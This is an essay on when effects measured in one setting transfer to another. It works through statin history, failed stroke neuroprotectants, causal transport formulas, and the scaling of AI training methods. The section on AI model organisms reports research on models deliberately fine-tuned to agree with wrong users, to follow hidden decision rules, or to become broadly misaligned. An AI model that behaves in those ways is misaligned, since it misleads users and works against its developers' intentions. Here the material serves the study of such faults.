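# Does an intervention need a known mechanism before it can be trusted in a new setting?

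## The question and the terms it needs

Extrapolation is the inference that an effect measured in one setting will also occur in another. Medicine depends on it. A company tests a new drug on mice, rats and monkeys before giving it to people, and if all three species improve, someone has to decide whether those results justify relying on the drug in humans. Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar decision. If a new training method improves three small language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text), the team must decide whether to use it on a model hundreds of times larger that may cost too much to train twice. In both cases, the people deciding may not know why the intervention works. Philosophers of science have argued for about two decades over whether they need to know.

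How sure investigators have to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In drug development, according to *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* (Parkkinen and Williamson, 2020), animal results about benefit only have to make the benefit credible enough to justify a human trial, which then supplies the main evidence. Animal results about safety carry more weight, because investigators must be fairly confident that a drug does no serious harm before the first volunteer takes it. Sometimes even the standard for benefit drops. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, the World Health Organization recommended certain unregistered treatments on animal and laboratory results alone, because leaving patients untreated was certain to be catastrophic.

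### Settings and validity

The study setting is the population, species or model in which researchers measured an effect. The target setting is where somebody wants to rely on that effect. Transfer, also called extrapolation, means inferring that the effect measured in the study setting will hold in the target setting.

A study can be right about its own subjects and still mislead about others. Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, use the standard terms internal and external validity, which they take from the methodologists Cook and Campbell. A study has internal validity if it supports a causal conclusion about the subjects in it, such as that the drug, and nothing else, made these rats recover. It has external validity if the conclusion also holds for other kinds of subject, at other places and times, and under other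 ways of measuring the cause and the effect.

The randomised controlled trial is the standard tool for internal validity. Investigators assign participants by chance to a group that receives the treatment or a control group that does not. This tends to make the two groups alike in everything else that could affect the outcome, including factors nobody has thought of, so the investigators can attribute a large enough difference in outcomes to the treatment. This design does not secure external validity. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, points out that a typical trial enrols hospital patients in one region who are not too young, too old, too ill or pregnant, while doctors treat a much wider group. Strict control can widen the gap between trial and practice, because patients at home do not take exact doses at exact times.

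### Mechanisms and moderators

A mechanism consists of the parts, activities and steps through which an intervention produces its effect. Williamson uses the word for both an organised system, such as the heart pumping blood, and a process that carries a signal from one place to another, such as the pulse travelling down a pacemaker's lead. Many mechanisms combine the two. The mechanism of a training method for a neural network would be the changes it makes to the network's internal computation and the way those changes alter the network's output.

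A moderator is a feature of a setting that changes the size or direction of an effect. An invented example shows why moderators matter for transfer. Suppose a treatment raises recovery by 10 percentage points in people who carry a certain gene and lowers it by 5 points in people who do not. In a study population where 80% carry the gene, the average effect is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 points, a net benefit. In a target population where 20% carry it, the average is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 points, a net harm. The study was correct, and the treatment affects carriers and non-carriers the same way in both populations, so the averages differ only because the share of carriers differs.

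Differences between species can matter in the same way. The International Agency for Research on Cancer found that d-limonene causes cancer in male rats. Williamson recounts that the agency did not extend this finding to humans because a protein specific to male rats caused the kidney damage.

Investigators can miss a moderator even when they know a good deal about the mechanism. TGN1412 is an antibody that activates T cells, a type of white blood cell. Researchers first tested it on two species of monkey whose receptor for the drug matched the human one in the part outside the cell. In the first human trial, six volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose that had caused the monkeys no adverse effect, and they suffered a cytokine storm, a runaway immune reaction. Parkkinen and Williamson cite a later explanation that the human cells that drove the reaction carry the receptor, while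 the equivalent cells in monkeys lack it. People had the mechanism seen in monkeys, but they also had another that the monkeys lacked.

### Evidence that something works and evidence of how

Evidence that an intervention changes an outcome differs from evidence of how it does so. A trial that counts recoveries gives evidence that a drug works, while a laboratory experiment showing that the drug blocks an enzyme gives evidence of one step in how it works. Either kind of evidence can exist without the other. When the cancer agency reviewed mobile phones, it had two large studies in which certain cancers were more common among the heaviest users, but only weak evidence of any process by which phones could cause them. Williamson reports that the agency judged chance or bias the most likely explanation, and that it neither established nor ruled out a causal link.

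Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, separates two meanings of "mechanistic evidence", a type of evidence and an object of evidence. Pérez-González and Iranzo adopt the second, so evidence counts as mechanistic if it is about a mechanism, whatever method produced it. Randomised trials can therefore provide it, as can autopsies, scans and computer simulations.

So one experiment can supply both. For example, a trial of a cholesterol drug can measure heart attacks, the outcome, and cholesterol, a step on the way to it. Williamson describes a less obvious way. If enough large, well-run trials agree, the effect is big, and investigators have ruled out bias, chance and other non-causal explanations, then some mechanism must connect the treatment to the outcome, even if nobody can say what it is. He adds that real evidence rarely meets these conditions.

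This argument shows that "known" is ambiguous. It can mean knowing that a mechanism exists or knowing its parts, which takes much more knowledge. Williamson requires only the first for a causal claim. But a mechanism's existence in the study setting settles little about transfer, because the target may lack a similar mechanism or have something that cancels it. According to *What is mechanistic evidence, and why do we need it for policy?* (Marchionni and Reijula, 2019), the most helpful evidence for transfer concerns the factors that "mediate and modulate" the effect, meaning its intermediate steps and its moderators.

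### How people train neural networks

A neural network is a large mathematical function, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. The largest language models have many billions. Training is the process of setting those numbers. A program feeds the network examples, computes a score called the loss that measures how wrong its outputs are, and changes every parameter slightly so as to reduce the loss. It then repeats this many thousands of times. In the simplest version each parameter *w* changes by the rule

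new *w* = old *w* − η × *g*

where *g*, the gradient, gives the rate at which the loss rises as *w* rises, and η (the Greek letter eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If *w* is 2.0, *g* is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new value is 1.95. With too small a learning rate training takes far too long, and with too large a one the steps overshoot and the loss may grow instead of shrinking. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes. The formula above is one optimiser, and others also use a running average of earlier gradients or give each parameter its own step size.

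Scale means the size of a model or of its training run. Developers usually train a model first on a very large, general body of text, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They compare the results using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A training method is an intervention in the same sense as a drug. The study setting may be a handful of small models, the target setting may be a large model, and the measured effect may be a change in a benchmark score.

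### Model organisms in biology and in AI

In biology, a model organism is a species that researchers study in place of humans. Parkkinen and Williamson's examples include monkeys, rats and yeast, and the choice depends on what researchers want to learn. They can use yeast to study how a drug acts on a single biochemical pathway that yeast and humans inherited from a common ancestor. Studies in yeast cannot show the drug's effect on a whole patient, which is harder to predict because many other processes in the body can alter it.

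AI researchers borrowed the term "model organism" for something slightly different, a model that someone has deliberately trained to show a fault so that others can study it. The talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, about work at that AI company, compares the practice to producing a disease in laboratory mice. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for instance, used small datasets to produce models with known faults, including a tendency to agree with users who are wrong, and then tested a training method on them.

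Such a model proves that the fault can occur, but it is weaker evidence of how often the fault would arise in ordinary development, so *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an Anthropic research proposal, treats the least realistic examples as existence proofs only. Damage to a model organism can also distort researchers' conclusions. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 small models that another group had fine-tuned to follow a hidden decision rule. The models scored 85.7% of their base model's mark on a benchmark of conversation quality. Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method, and where general abilities recovered most, one tool for reading a model's internal activity also tended to get better at revealing the hidden rule. This is a correlation, but it is a reason to doubt that a tool's record on damaged models will carry over to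 healthy ones.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, studies how fine-tuning a language model on narrowly harmful data can make it misaligned (disposed to act against its developers' intentions) across a broad range of subjects. Experts surveyed before the effect was first published had not expected it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports an attempt to undo the effect by removing a pattern of internal activity associated with misalignment from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Misaligned behaviour became less common when the pattern came from that same model, but more common when it came from a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on insecure computer code. The experiment provided both kinds of evidence, a change in the outcome and a clue to an internal cause, and it identified the training data as a moderator strong enough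 to reverse the result.

### Three positions

One view is that applying an intervention in a new setting requires evidence of mechanism. In the version Williamson defends, investigators must show that the mechanisms in the new setting are similar enough to those in the study setting, but they need not know every detail of those mechanisms.

Another position is that an intervention's success in enough settings is reason enough to infer that it will work in the next. Philosophers call this inference enumerative induction. Parkkinen and Williamson consider it risky, because humans may respond differently even when many animals respond alike.

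Pérez-González and Iranzo hold a third view, that evidence of mechanism is useful mainly for detecting when a transfer will fail. One relevant difference is enough to block the inference, while proving that the mechanisms in the two settings are similar would require knowing nearly all the places where they might differ.

Each has an obvious difficulty. To show that the target is similar, investigators may already need to know the effect there. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle and tried to escape it by comparing mechanisms only at the stages most likely to differ. Counting successes doesn't show which untested settings are too different. And a difference that seems to block a transfer can matter less than people thought. The cancer agency lowered its rating of the plasticiser DEHP in 2000 because the process that caused tumours in rats and mice seemed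 irrelevant to humans, then raised it again in 2011 after evidence of further pathways, some of which humans share.

### How the cases were chosen

The nine cases were chosen to differ in whether the people who relied on the intervention knew its mechanism and whether the effect transferred. If every case paired a known mechanism with success, we couldn't tell whether the knowledge had helped. Statins had a known mechanism and work in patients, although the first tests in rats failed. Heart rhythm drugs had a plausible mechanism, but more patients died on them. Some drugs help people although their mechanism is unknown or was first explained wrongly, and stroke drugs that succeeded in many animal studies failed in patients. Two US drug rules show what regulators ask for when they ask for a mechanism. The machine learning cases are a theory for carrying learning rates from small networks to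 large ones, improvements to optimisers and network designs whose benefits shrink with scale, safety training methods found by an automated search, and inoculation prompting, a safety method with a partial explanation.

Cases like these can test an argument. A sound transfer made without evidence of mechanism would count against the claim that such evidence is always necessary. It would count less against Williamson's thesis about causal claims, since Williamson claims only that one "normally" needs to establish a mechanism. The transfer must be sound as well as successful, because a transfer can succeed by luck, and Williamson warns that some real discoveries rested on flawed methods. Chosen cases cannot give a success rate. If we pick four successes and four failures, half of the transfers in our sample will have succeeded, whatever the true proportion. To estimate that proportion, we would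 need a list of attempted transfers compiled without regard to outcome, including the many that nobody published.

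## Statins: a known mechanism and conflicting animal results

Statins are drugs that lower blood cholesterol, which reduces the risk of heart attacks. Tens of millions of people take them. Yet compactin, the first statin, had no lasting effect on cholesterol in rats, the first animals to receive it. Its discoverers knew which enzyme it blocked, and they had to decide whether its failure in rats was a reason to expect failure in people.

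### From a mould to the first patients

The body gets cholesterol from food and also makes its own, mostly in the liver, through a chain of about 30 chemical reactions. The enzyme HMG-CoA reductase controls the speed of the whole chain by carrying out an early step, which turns HMG-CoA into mevalonate. Human livers make more cholesterol than people absorb from food, so Akira Endo, a biochemist at the Japanese company Sankyo, expected that blocking the enzyme would lower blood cholesterol. *A historical perspective on the discovery of statins* (Endo, 2010) describes how his group searched thousands of fungi for a substance that would do this. In 1973 they isolated compactin from a mould found on rice.

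Compactin resembles HMG-CoA closely enough to compete with it to bind the enzyme. In cultured mammalian cells, less than half a microgram per litre halved the production of sterols, the family of molecules that includes cholesterol. Very large amounts stopped the cells from growing, but adding a little mevalonate, the product of the blocked reaction, restored their growth. This is good evidence that compactin acts by blocking that reaction, because mevalonate would not have rescued the cells if compactin had poisoned them in some other way.

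In 1974 Sankyo's biologists fed compactin to rats for a week, and the rats' blood cholesterol did not fall. Endo recalls that he then had no hope of persuading the biologists to try it in dogs or monkeys. The company let his group continue, and the group spent two years studying how compactin worked and why the rats had not responded.

The next species tested was the hen, partly by luck. Noritoshi Kitano, a Sankyo pathologist, already kept laying hens for research and agreed to test compactin on them in early 1976. Their blood cholesterol fell by 34% after two weeks, according to Endo (2008), in *A gift from nature*. Endo (1980), in *Cholesterol-lowering action of ML-236B in various animal species* (a Japanese paper that uses compactin's laboratory code), compared the results across species. Mice, rats and hamsters showed no detectable change in cholesterol at daily doses as high as 500 to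 2,000 mg per kilogram of body weight. Hens, rabbits, dogs, monkeys and people responded to between 1 and 50 mg per kilogram, at most a tenth of those rodent doses.

In February 1978, the physician Akira Yamamoto gave the drug to the first patient, an 18-year-old woman in Osaka with a severe inherited form of high cholesterol. Sankyo had not approved the study. Her cholesterol dropped from 1,000 to about 700 mg per decilitre, but the high dose caused muscle damage and signs of liver trouble, which went away when he stopped the drug. Yamamoto then treated a small group of patients with less severe disorders, and their cholesterol fell by roughly 30% on average without severe side effects. The biographical article *Akira Endo* reports falls of 20% to 40% in Japanese trials at doses of only 15 to 60 mg a day.

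### Why the rats did not respond

A single dose of compactin did lower cholesterol in rats, Endo reports, but the fall was measurable only between the third and eighth hours. The rats' livers then made more of the enzyme that the drug blocks. With repeated doses, enzyme levels rose to between 8 and 10 times normal, enough to cancel the drug's effect on sterol production.

The explanation was incomplete. Endo, Tsujita and colleagues (1979), in *Effects of ML-236B on cholesterol metabolism in mice and rats*, also found that treated animals excreted less bile acid. The liver makes bile acids from cholesterol, so less cholesterol left the body by this route. They concluded that the changes explained the drug's failure "at least partly". A later review, *Statins*, gives another reason: rats have little LDL (low-density lipoprotein, the particle that carries much of the cholesterol in human blood).

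Human cells, like rat livers, compensate for the drug. In a 1978 experiment with Endo's group, Michael Brown and Joseph Goldstein, American researchers who later won a Nobel Prize for their work on cholesterol, added compactin to human cells. The cells made much more of the enzyme, but it stayed inactive as long as compactin was present. The drug's effect therefore depended on whether the extra enzyme was enough to overcome it.

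In 1981 Brown and Goldstein reported the last part of the mechanism. Lovastatin, a close relative of compactin, caused dogs' livers to produce more LDL receptors, the proteins that pull LDL out of the blood. This helps to explain why, as Endo writes, cholesterol in Yamamoto's first patient did not fall as far as expected. People with her disease have faulty LDL receptors. So when Endo moved from rats to hens, he knew where the drug acted, but not fully how its action there lowered blood cholesterol.

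This partial knowledge gave the group a reason to think the result was peculiar to rats, and therefore to test another species, but it did not show that people would respond. This fits well with Pérez-González and Iranzo's view that one relevant difference can block a transfer, although the transfer here was an unusual one, from failure in rats to failure in people. Without that inference, the group could not conclude either way about people, and the positive evidence came from tests in hens, dogs and monkeys.

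Researchers at Beecham, in Britain, also discovered compactin around this time, but they did not develop it as a cholesterol drug because it failed in rats and mice. Endo adds that the enzyme rose strongly in those animals too, so it isn't clear that Beecham lacked the explanation. Sankyo also had the results from Kitano's hens. Because the companies differed in several ways, comparing them can't show how much the explanation helped Sankyo. Most of the story also comes from Endo, looking back on his own success.

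### What the trials in patients added

Compactin never reached the market. Sankyo stopped developing it in August 1980, and Endo believes this was because of a report of lymphomas, a type of cancer, in dogs that had received 100 or 200 mg per kilogram every day for two years. Patients needed less than 1 mg per kilogram. Endo argues from the dose alone that Sankyo could have continued, and he offers no mechanism for the tumours. Merck, the American company developing lovastatin, halted its trials because of rumours about the tumours. It began large trials in 1984, after doctors got striking results in patients whom other drugs had not helped. New long-term studies in dogs found no tumours, and US regulators approved lovastatin in 1987.

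An unexplained result in one species had again delayed a drug that later proved useful. But Merck's delay was easier to justify than the other one. Merck had good reason to stop on weaker evidence, because a wrong guess about cancer injures people, which is worse than wasting a trial on a wrong guess about benefit.

Lovastatin's approval did not settle whether lowering cholesterol with it would save lives, although there was already some evidence that it could. *An interpretive history of the cholesterol controversy, part V* (Steinberg, 2006) describes a large randomised trial from 1984 in which cholestyramine, an older drug that works in the gut, reduced coronary heart disease events by lowering cholesterol. The trial supported the later part of the mechanism, from cholesterol to disease, but could not rule out that a statin would do harm by some other route.

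Like statins, the earlier drug triparanol blocked the production of cholesterol, but it did so at the end of the chain of reactions, so other sterols built up in the body. It went on sale in the United States in 1959 and left the market in 1962. According to the FDA, the US drug regulator, the company had falsified laboratory data to leave out cataracts in rats and dogs, and some patients developed cataracts as well. The animal results had correctly pointed to this risk, but knowing that a drug blocks cholesterol production was a poor guide to its safety, because the consequences depended on which step it blocked.

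The Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study (4S), published in 1994, measured survival, the outcome patients care about most. It gave 4,444 people with heart disease either simvastatin, a successor to lovastatin, or a placebo. Naked Capitalism's *What if Medicine Were Taught Like a Science, Part 2* (2022) reports that after more than five years, 8% of the statin group and 12% of the placebo group had died. On those rounded figures, treating 25 people for that period prevented about one death. Later trials brought the total to about 90,000 participants, and Endo reports that statins consistently lowered LDL by 25% to 35% and reduced heart attacks by 25% to 30% in these trials.

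The animal tests of compactin could not have replaced 4S, because they went no further than measuring blood cholesterol. No single species was a good substitute for people at every step from the drug to cholesterol to the arteries. Dogs were a good model of how a statin affects cholesterol but a poor model of how cholesterol affects arteries. Researchers had shown in 1913 that feeding cholesterol to rabbits damages their arteries, but dogs and rats proved resistant.

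### Four ways to reason from animals to people

In *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, Parkkinen and Williamson use the statins to illustrate four strategies for extrapolating from animals to humans: enumerative induction, phylogenetic reasoning, robustness analysis and comparative process tracing. The strategies would have led to different conclusions from the compactin data, and those conclusions also depend on when the strategies are applied.

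In 1974, enumerative induction favoured dropping compactin, because the drug had failed in the only species tested. By 1980, it had succeeded in four species (hens, rabbits, dogs and monkeys) and failed in three (mice, rats and hamsters). Treating people as another random draw from the same collection gives a probability of success of about 4/7, or 57%. But nobody had picked the species at random, and a laboratory's count could have ranged from no successes in three if it kept only rodents to four out of four if it kept none. An unbroken run of successes can also mislead, as it did with the stroke drugs discussed later.

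Phylogenetic reasoning uses the family tree of species. Researchers observe a trait in several related species and infer that their common ancestor had it. Then they show that humans descend from the same ancestor, and infer that humans probably have the trait too. The argument works because evolution modifies existing traits, which limits how much related species can differ.

This reasoning is strong for the enzyme itself, since even yeast has a version of it. Parkkinen and Williamson describe an experiment in which Maciejak and colleagues looked for side effects inside the cell by testing four statins on yeast, including a strain carrying the human gene for the enzyme. Yeast also responded to statins by raising the activity of many genes in the pathway, although it makes a different sterol from ours. Human cells in culture gave a matching result.

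Parkkinen and Williamson think phylogenetic arguments rarely justify conclusions about a whole animal, because another mechanism may cancel or reverse the effect (they call this masking). The compactin results suggest that such arguments can sometimes be a little more useful than that. Genetic studies now show that rodents and rabbits are more closely related to humans than dogs are, so ranking species by relatedness alone would have wrongly favoured the rat over the dog. A better argument, which requires no knowledge of the enzyme, uses the pattern of results across the evolutionary tree. Hens, dogs, rabbits and monkeys all responded, and the only failures were in one group of rodents. The simplest explanation is that the common ancestor of all these species would have responded and that something changed on the line leading to mice, rats and hamsters, which doesn't include humans. This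 suggests that compactin would work in humans, though it can't exclude a separate change on the human line.

Robustness analysis looks for a result that persists across models with different weaknesses. Every species differs from humans in some way that could produce a misleading result. But if hens, dogs and monkeys differ from humans in unrelated ways, they are unlikely to all mislead in the same direction, and a shared mechanism better explains their agreement. Similar species add little evidence. Statins probably failed in mice, rats and hamsters for the same reason, so those three failures should count as closer to one.

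The strategy also requires investigators to explain the exceptions. For compactin, that meant finding that the enzyme rose in rats and then asking whether the same rise would defeat the drug in people. Someone using robustness analysis in 1980 would have concluded that compactin deserved human trials and that the main remaining doubt was the incomplete explanation of the rodent results. Parkkinen and Williamson insist on explaining the exceptions. In their view, agreement among varied species does not rule out masking in humans if investigators know nothing about the mechanisms.

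They conclude that a strategy is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the mechanisms are similar. They accept that one can count successes and infer a shared mechanism as the best explanation, but they call this error-prone. Their ranking seems right for deciding whether to give people a drug. It is less obviously right for the decision that mattered most in 1976, which was whether to test the drug in a few hens. That experiment cost little and risked no patients, so a plausible guess about rat livers was enough to justify it.

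### Comparative process tracing and the extrapolator's circle

Steel developed comparative process tracing to escape the extrapolator's circle. Suppose a drug X changes an intermediate quantity Z in animals, and Z changes the outcome Y. Investigators want to know whether X also changes Y in people. To check whether people have the same mechanism, they would have to show that X changes Z in people and that Z changes Y in people. Once they know both, they can usually answer the question from the human evidence alone, which makes the animal study redundant. To escape the circle, a method must work with only partial knowledge of the mechanism in people, too little to answer the question without the animal study.

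Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, sets out Steel's method in two steps:

1. Investigators work out the mechanism in the study population. They list the traces that the proposed mechanism would leave, preferably traces that nothing else would leave, and check whether these are present.
2. They compare the study and target populations at a "downstream bottleneck", a stage close to the outcome through which any effect of the intervention must pass.

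If the drug can affect the outcome only through one stage of its mechanism, a bottleneck, then earlier differences between the two populations matter only if they change what happens at that stage. Investigators who find the populations alike from the bottleneck onwards therefore do not need to compare every earlier part.

Steel's own example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould on food. It causes cancer in several animal species, but the strength of the effect depends on how each species breaks the poison down. People who had eaten it had higher rates of liver cancer, but they also had high rates of hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer, so investigators could not tell from the human data which was responsible. In such a case, an investigator can check exposed people for signs of the later stages of the mechanism found in animals, such as characteristic damage to the DNA of liver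 cells.

The method gives a mixed result when applied to compactin. The first step worked in rats, where the group traced the drug's effect to the enzyme and found the compensating rise in it. For the second step, they needed to check a stage near the outcome, such as whether a human liver still makes less cholesterol after a week on the drug. Nobody could check this in 1976, because no human had taken compactin, and giving it to someone would have been the experiment they were trying to justify. They could have studied human cells instead, but the 1978 experiment showed that those cells also produce more of the enzyme. An investigator who checked only whether this response occurred would have grouped humans with rats. To distinguish them, the investigator had to know how large the response was in a living liver.

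Khosrowi distinguishes attributive from predictive extrapolation. In attributive extrapolation, people in the target population have already had the exposure and the outcome, and investigators want to know whether the exposure caused the outcome. In predictive extrapolation, neither has happened yet. The aflatoxin case is attributive, while compactin in 1976 was predictive. Investigators can examine the traces of a past exposure, but before the exposure happens, the late stages of the mechanism, which are the most useful to compare, may provide no evidence. Khosrowi argues that comparative process tracing is therefore unlikely to help with prediction if researchers rely only on the observational statistics that economists prefer, and he suggests that they also consider qualitative evidence.

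In *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, Khosrowi (2021) generalizes the circle into what he calls the extrapolator's bind. A strategy must not require more evidence about the target than researchers can get, and the original study must still contribute to the conclusion. How hard this is depends on the question. Showing that a drug will have some effect in people takes less evidence than showing that it will have the same effect as in monkeys, or predicting the size of the effect.

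The philosopher Francesco Guala challenges Steel's method on different grounds. Parkkinen and Williamson cite him for the point that evidence of similarity can be indirect, resting on similar function or a well-confirmed theory rather than detailed knowledge of bottlenecks. For example, an engineer who has tested a short beam can predict how a longer one will bend without tracing the forces through every part of it, because the theory of beams has passed many tests. If Guala is right, some extrapolation needs no process tracing. It still needs a reason to think the two settings are alike, and in 1976 no theory of liver chemistry was good enough to predict how far a given species would compensate for compactin.

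### The transport formula

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim approached the problem mathematically. They worked out when an experimental result from one population, combined with ordinary observations from another, is enough to calculate the effect in the second. One of their simplest results is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here y is an outcome, such as recovery, and x is a treatment. The expression do(x) means that somebody sets the treatment, as in an experiment, rather than just observing who takes it. P stands for probabilities in the study population and P* for probabilities in the target population. z is a feature that people have before treatment, and Σ_z means adding up over all its values. The investigator weights the study's result for each value of z by the share of the target population with that value, as in the earlier gene example.

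The formula follows from the rule of total probability and two assumptions. Under that rule, the overall chance of recovery in the target is the chance for each kind of person multiplied by that kind's share under treatment, then added up. The first assumption is that treatment does not change z, so the shares under treatment are the same as those observed beforehand. The second is that treatment leads to recovery equally often in both populations among people with the same z, so the study's results can be used in place of the target's missing ones. The study must also include every kind of person found in the target, or there will be no result to reweight for the kinds it left out.

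Suppose that half of untreated people recover, with or without a certain feature z. With the drug, 70% of people with z recover and 50% of those without it, so the drug benefits only people with z, by 20 percentage points. In the study population, 80% have z, so 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66% recover with treatment, a benefit of 16 points over the 50% who recover untreated. In the target population, only 30% have z, and the formula gives 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50 = 56%, a benefit of 6 points. For this calculation, the investigator only has to find out how many people in the target population have z, without giving any of them the drug.

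Now suppose the investigator does not know about z and records sex instead. Both populations are half female, and z is equally common among men and women. The study shows a benefit of 16 points in each sex, so the formula gives 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 16 = 16 points for the target, but the true benefit is still 6. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake, because the formula assumes that the investigator has chosen the right variable.

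Even with the right z, Khosrowi points out, methods of this kind assume that the mechanisms have the same structure in both populations and that particular relationships match in form and strength. An example adapted from his earlier paper shows why strength matters. Suppose smaller classes raise test scores by 2 + 3w points in the study population, where w measures the quality of the teachers. For a target where w is 0.5, reweighting predicts a gain of 3.5 points. But if good teachers make less use of small classes there, and the true rule is 2 − w, the gain is only 1.5 points. To learn the second rule directly, researchers would have to vary class sizes in the target, which is the experiment they hoped to avoid, so this is another form of the extrapolator's circle.

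### Finding the feature that matters

Investigators can sometimes find the feature z without knowing a mechanism. If z varies within the study and they measured it, they can compare the effect in people with and without it. They must be careful about how many features they try. With 20 independent features that make no difference, and the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm, the chance that at least one will look important is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A new study can check a promising feature without anyone knowing why it matters.

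Comparing several settings can also help. A statistician who knew nothing about liver enzymes could have noticed that compactin failed in all three rodents and worked in the other four species. Taking either "is a rodent" or "weighs less than a kilogram" as z separates the seven species equally well and leads to the right prediction for humans. But the two rules lead to different predictions for the capybara, a rodent the size of a large dog, and the seven results give no reason to prefer either rule. Investigators who know that compactin fails where the liver makes enough extra enzyme to overcome it could measure that enzyme in a capybara after a few doses, before committing to a long study.

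Knowing a mechanism doesn't guarantee finding every such feature, as TGN1412 showed. But it is especially useful when z does not vary in the study. If every participant has the feature, no comparison among them can reveal that it matters, however large the study is. Investigators then need either results from a setting where the feature is missing or enough understanding of how the treatment works to suspect that its effect depends on the feature.

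## Stroke drugs: success in many animal studies and failure in patients

Endo's group had conflicting results for compactin from seven species. Stroke researchers had thousands of animal experiments, most of which favoured the treatment being tested, but almost none of those treatments helped patients.

An ischaemic stroke occurs when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Cells that get no blood die within minutes, and others around them die over the next few hours, leaving an area of dead tissue called an infarct. Doctors can dissolve the clot with a drug called alteplase or pull it out through a thin tube (thrombectomy). For decades researchers have also looked for neuroprotectants, drugs that would keep brain cells alive while their blood supply is reduced. They had reason to expect such drugs to work, because cells short of blood release so much glutamate, a signalling chemical, that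 it overexcites and kills their neighbours. These cells also produce free radicals, reactive molecules that damage cells. A typical neuroprotectant blocks one step in one of these processes.

### A thousand candidate treatments

O'Collins, Macleod and colleagues (2006), in *1,026 Experimental Treatments in Acute Stroke*, searched about 3,500 papers published between 1957 and 2003 and found 1,026 treatments. Researchers had tested 912 only in the laboratory, 97 in both the laboratory and patients, and 17 only in patients. In experiments that cut off the blood to one part of an animal's brain, the treatment did significantly better than no treatment in 62% of results, no differently in 34% and worse in 4%.

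Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga (2018) report in *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity* that alteplase was the only one of more than a thousand stroke drugs to reach clinical use. They call even its benefits controversial, although Bath, Howard and Hacke (2025) treat them as settled in *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*.

Alteplase did poorly in animals, reducing infarcts by only 4% on average over 86 studies, compared with about 25% across all treatments. The 4% appears to include one hamster study in which alteplase increased the damage by 1,250%, but leaving that study out raises the average only to about 19%. A ranking of drugs by their animal results would have put the one that succeeded in patients below dozens that failed. Many experimenters block the artery with a thread, which alteplase can't dissolve. O'Collins and colleagues note that clot-dissolving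 drugs do better in animals when the blockage is a real clot. Someone who knew that alteplase works by dissolving clots would have given the thread experiments less weight.

Not every failure in patients was a failed transfer from animals. For 51% of the 114 treatments that reached patients, doctors reported using the treatment before anyone reported testing it in an animal with a blockage in one part of the brain. The treatments that reached patients also did not clearly work better in animals than those that stayed in the laboratory. They reduced infarcts by an average of 31%, compared with 24% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

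O'Collins and colleagues also sorted the treatments into ten groups by their supposed mechanism, such as blocking glutamate or reducing inflammation. The size of the benefit in animals was unrelated to the group. They suggest that a stroke may cause damage in many ways at once, or that the accepted account of stroke may be wrong. They also suggest that such experiments may show a "baseline" benefit whatever the treatment. If so, the similar results for unrelated drugs came partly from something the experiments had in common.

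Finally, they scored each treatment from 0 to 10 for how widely researchers had tested it. The criteria included testing in two or more laboratories, in two or more species, in both sexes, in old or sick animals, and at least an hour after the blockage. Treatments with high scores tended to have average benefits close to 25%, partly because an average over many experiments is less likely to be extreme than the result of one or two. Two treatments, brain cooling and a drug called NXY-059, combined broad testing with a large effect. NXY-059 scored 10 and had an average benefit of 43%.

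### NXY-059, from rats to 5,000 patients

NXY-059, a drug that traps free radicals, had already protected rats when Marshall, Duffin and colleagues tested it in marmosets, which are small monkeys (*NXY-059, a free radical--trapping agent, substantially lessens the functional disability*, 2001). They trained 12 animals on tasks that measured movement and spatial awareness, permanently blocked an artery in each animal's brain, and started an infusion of the drug or salt water five minutes later. The treated marmosets were much less disabled. In a later study of 44 marmosets, the researchers waited four hours before treating.

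In *Effects of NXY-059 in experimental stroke*, Bath, Gray and colleagues later gathered 15 studies, four of them unpublished, from 12 laboratories. These covered 544 rats, 32 marmosets and 9 mice. The drug shrank infarcts and reduced movement problems whether the blockage was temporary or permanent.

The first large trial in patients, SAINT I, enrolled 1,722 people within six hours of a stroke and gave them a three-day infusion of NXY-059 or a placebo. The odds of less disability after 90 days, the main outcome, were 1.20 times as high with the drug (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.42), which was barely statistically significant. Separate scales of neurological function and daily activities showed no benefit.

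SAINT II repeated the test in 3,306 patients. *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (2007) reports an odds ratio of 0.94 (0.83 to 1.06), and no secondary measure favoured the drug. Pooling the two trials, with more weight given to the more precise one, gives an odds ratio of about 1.02 (0.92 to 1.13). The promising result of SAINT I was therefore probably due to chance.

After this failure, *Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia* reviewed the animal studies, including nine publications that measured infarcts in a total of 408 animals. Overall, the drug reduced infarct volume by 43%, but the reduction was 20% in studies that reported assigning animals at random and 53% in those that did not. Similarly, it was 25% in studies that reported hiding the assignment from the person who caused the stroke and 54% in those that did not.

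Such flaws could make a drug look more effective than it is. A researcher who picks rats by hand may give the drug to the livelier ones, and one who knows which rat will get the drug may block its artery less completely. Some researchers also misunderstood randomisation. In a survey of people who had published animal stroke studies, some described their animals as randomised because they had been "chosen at random from the cage".

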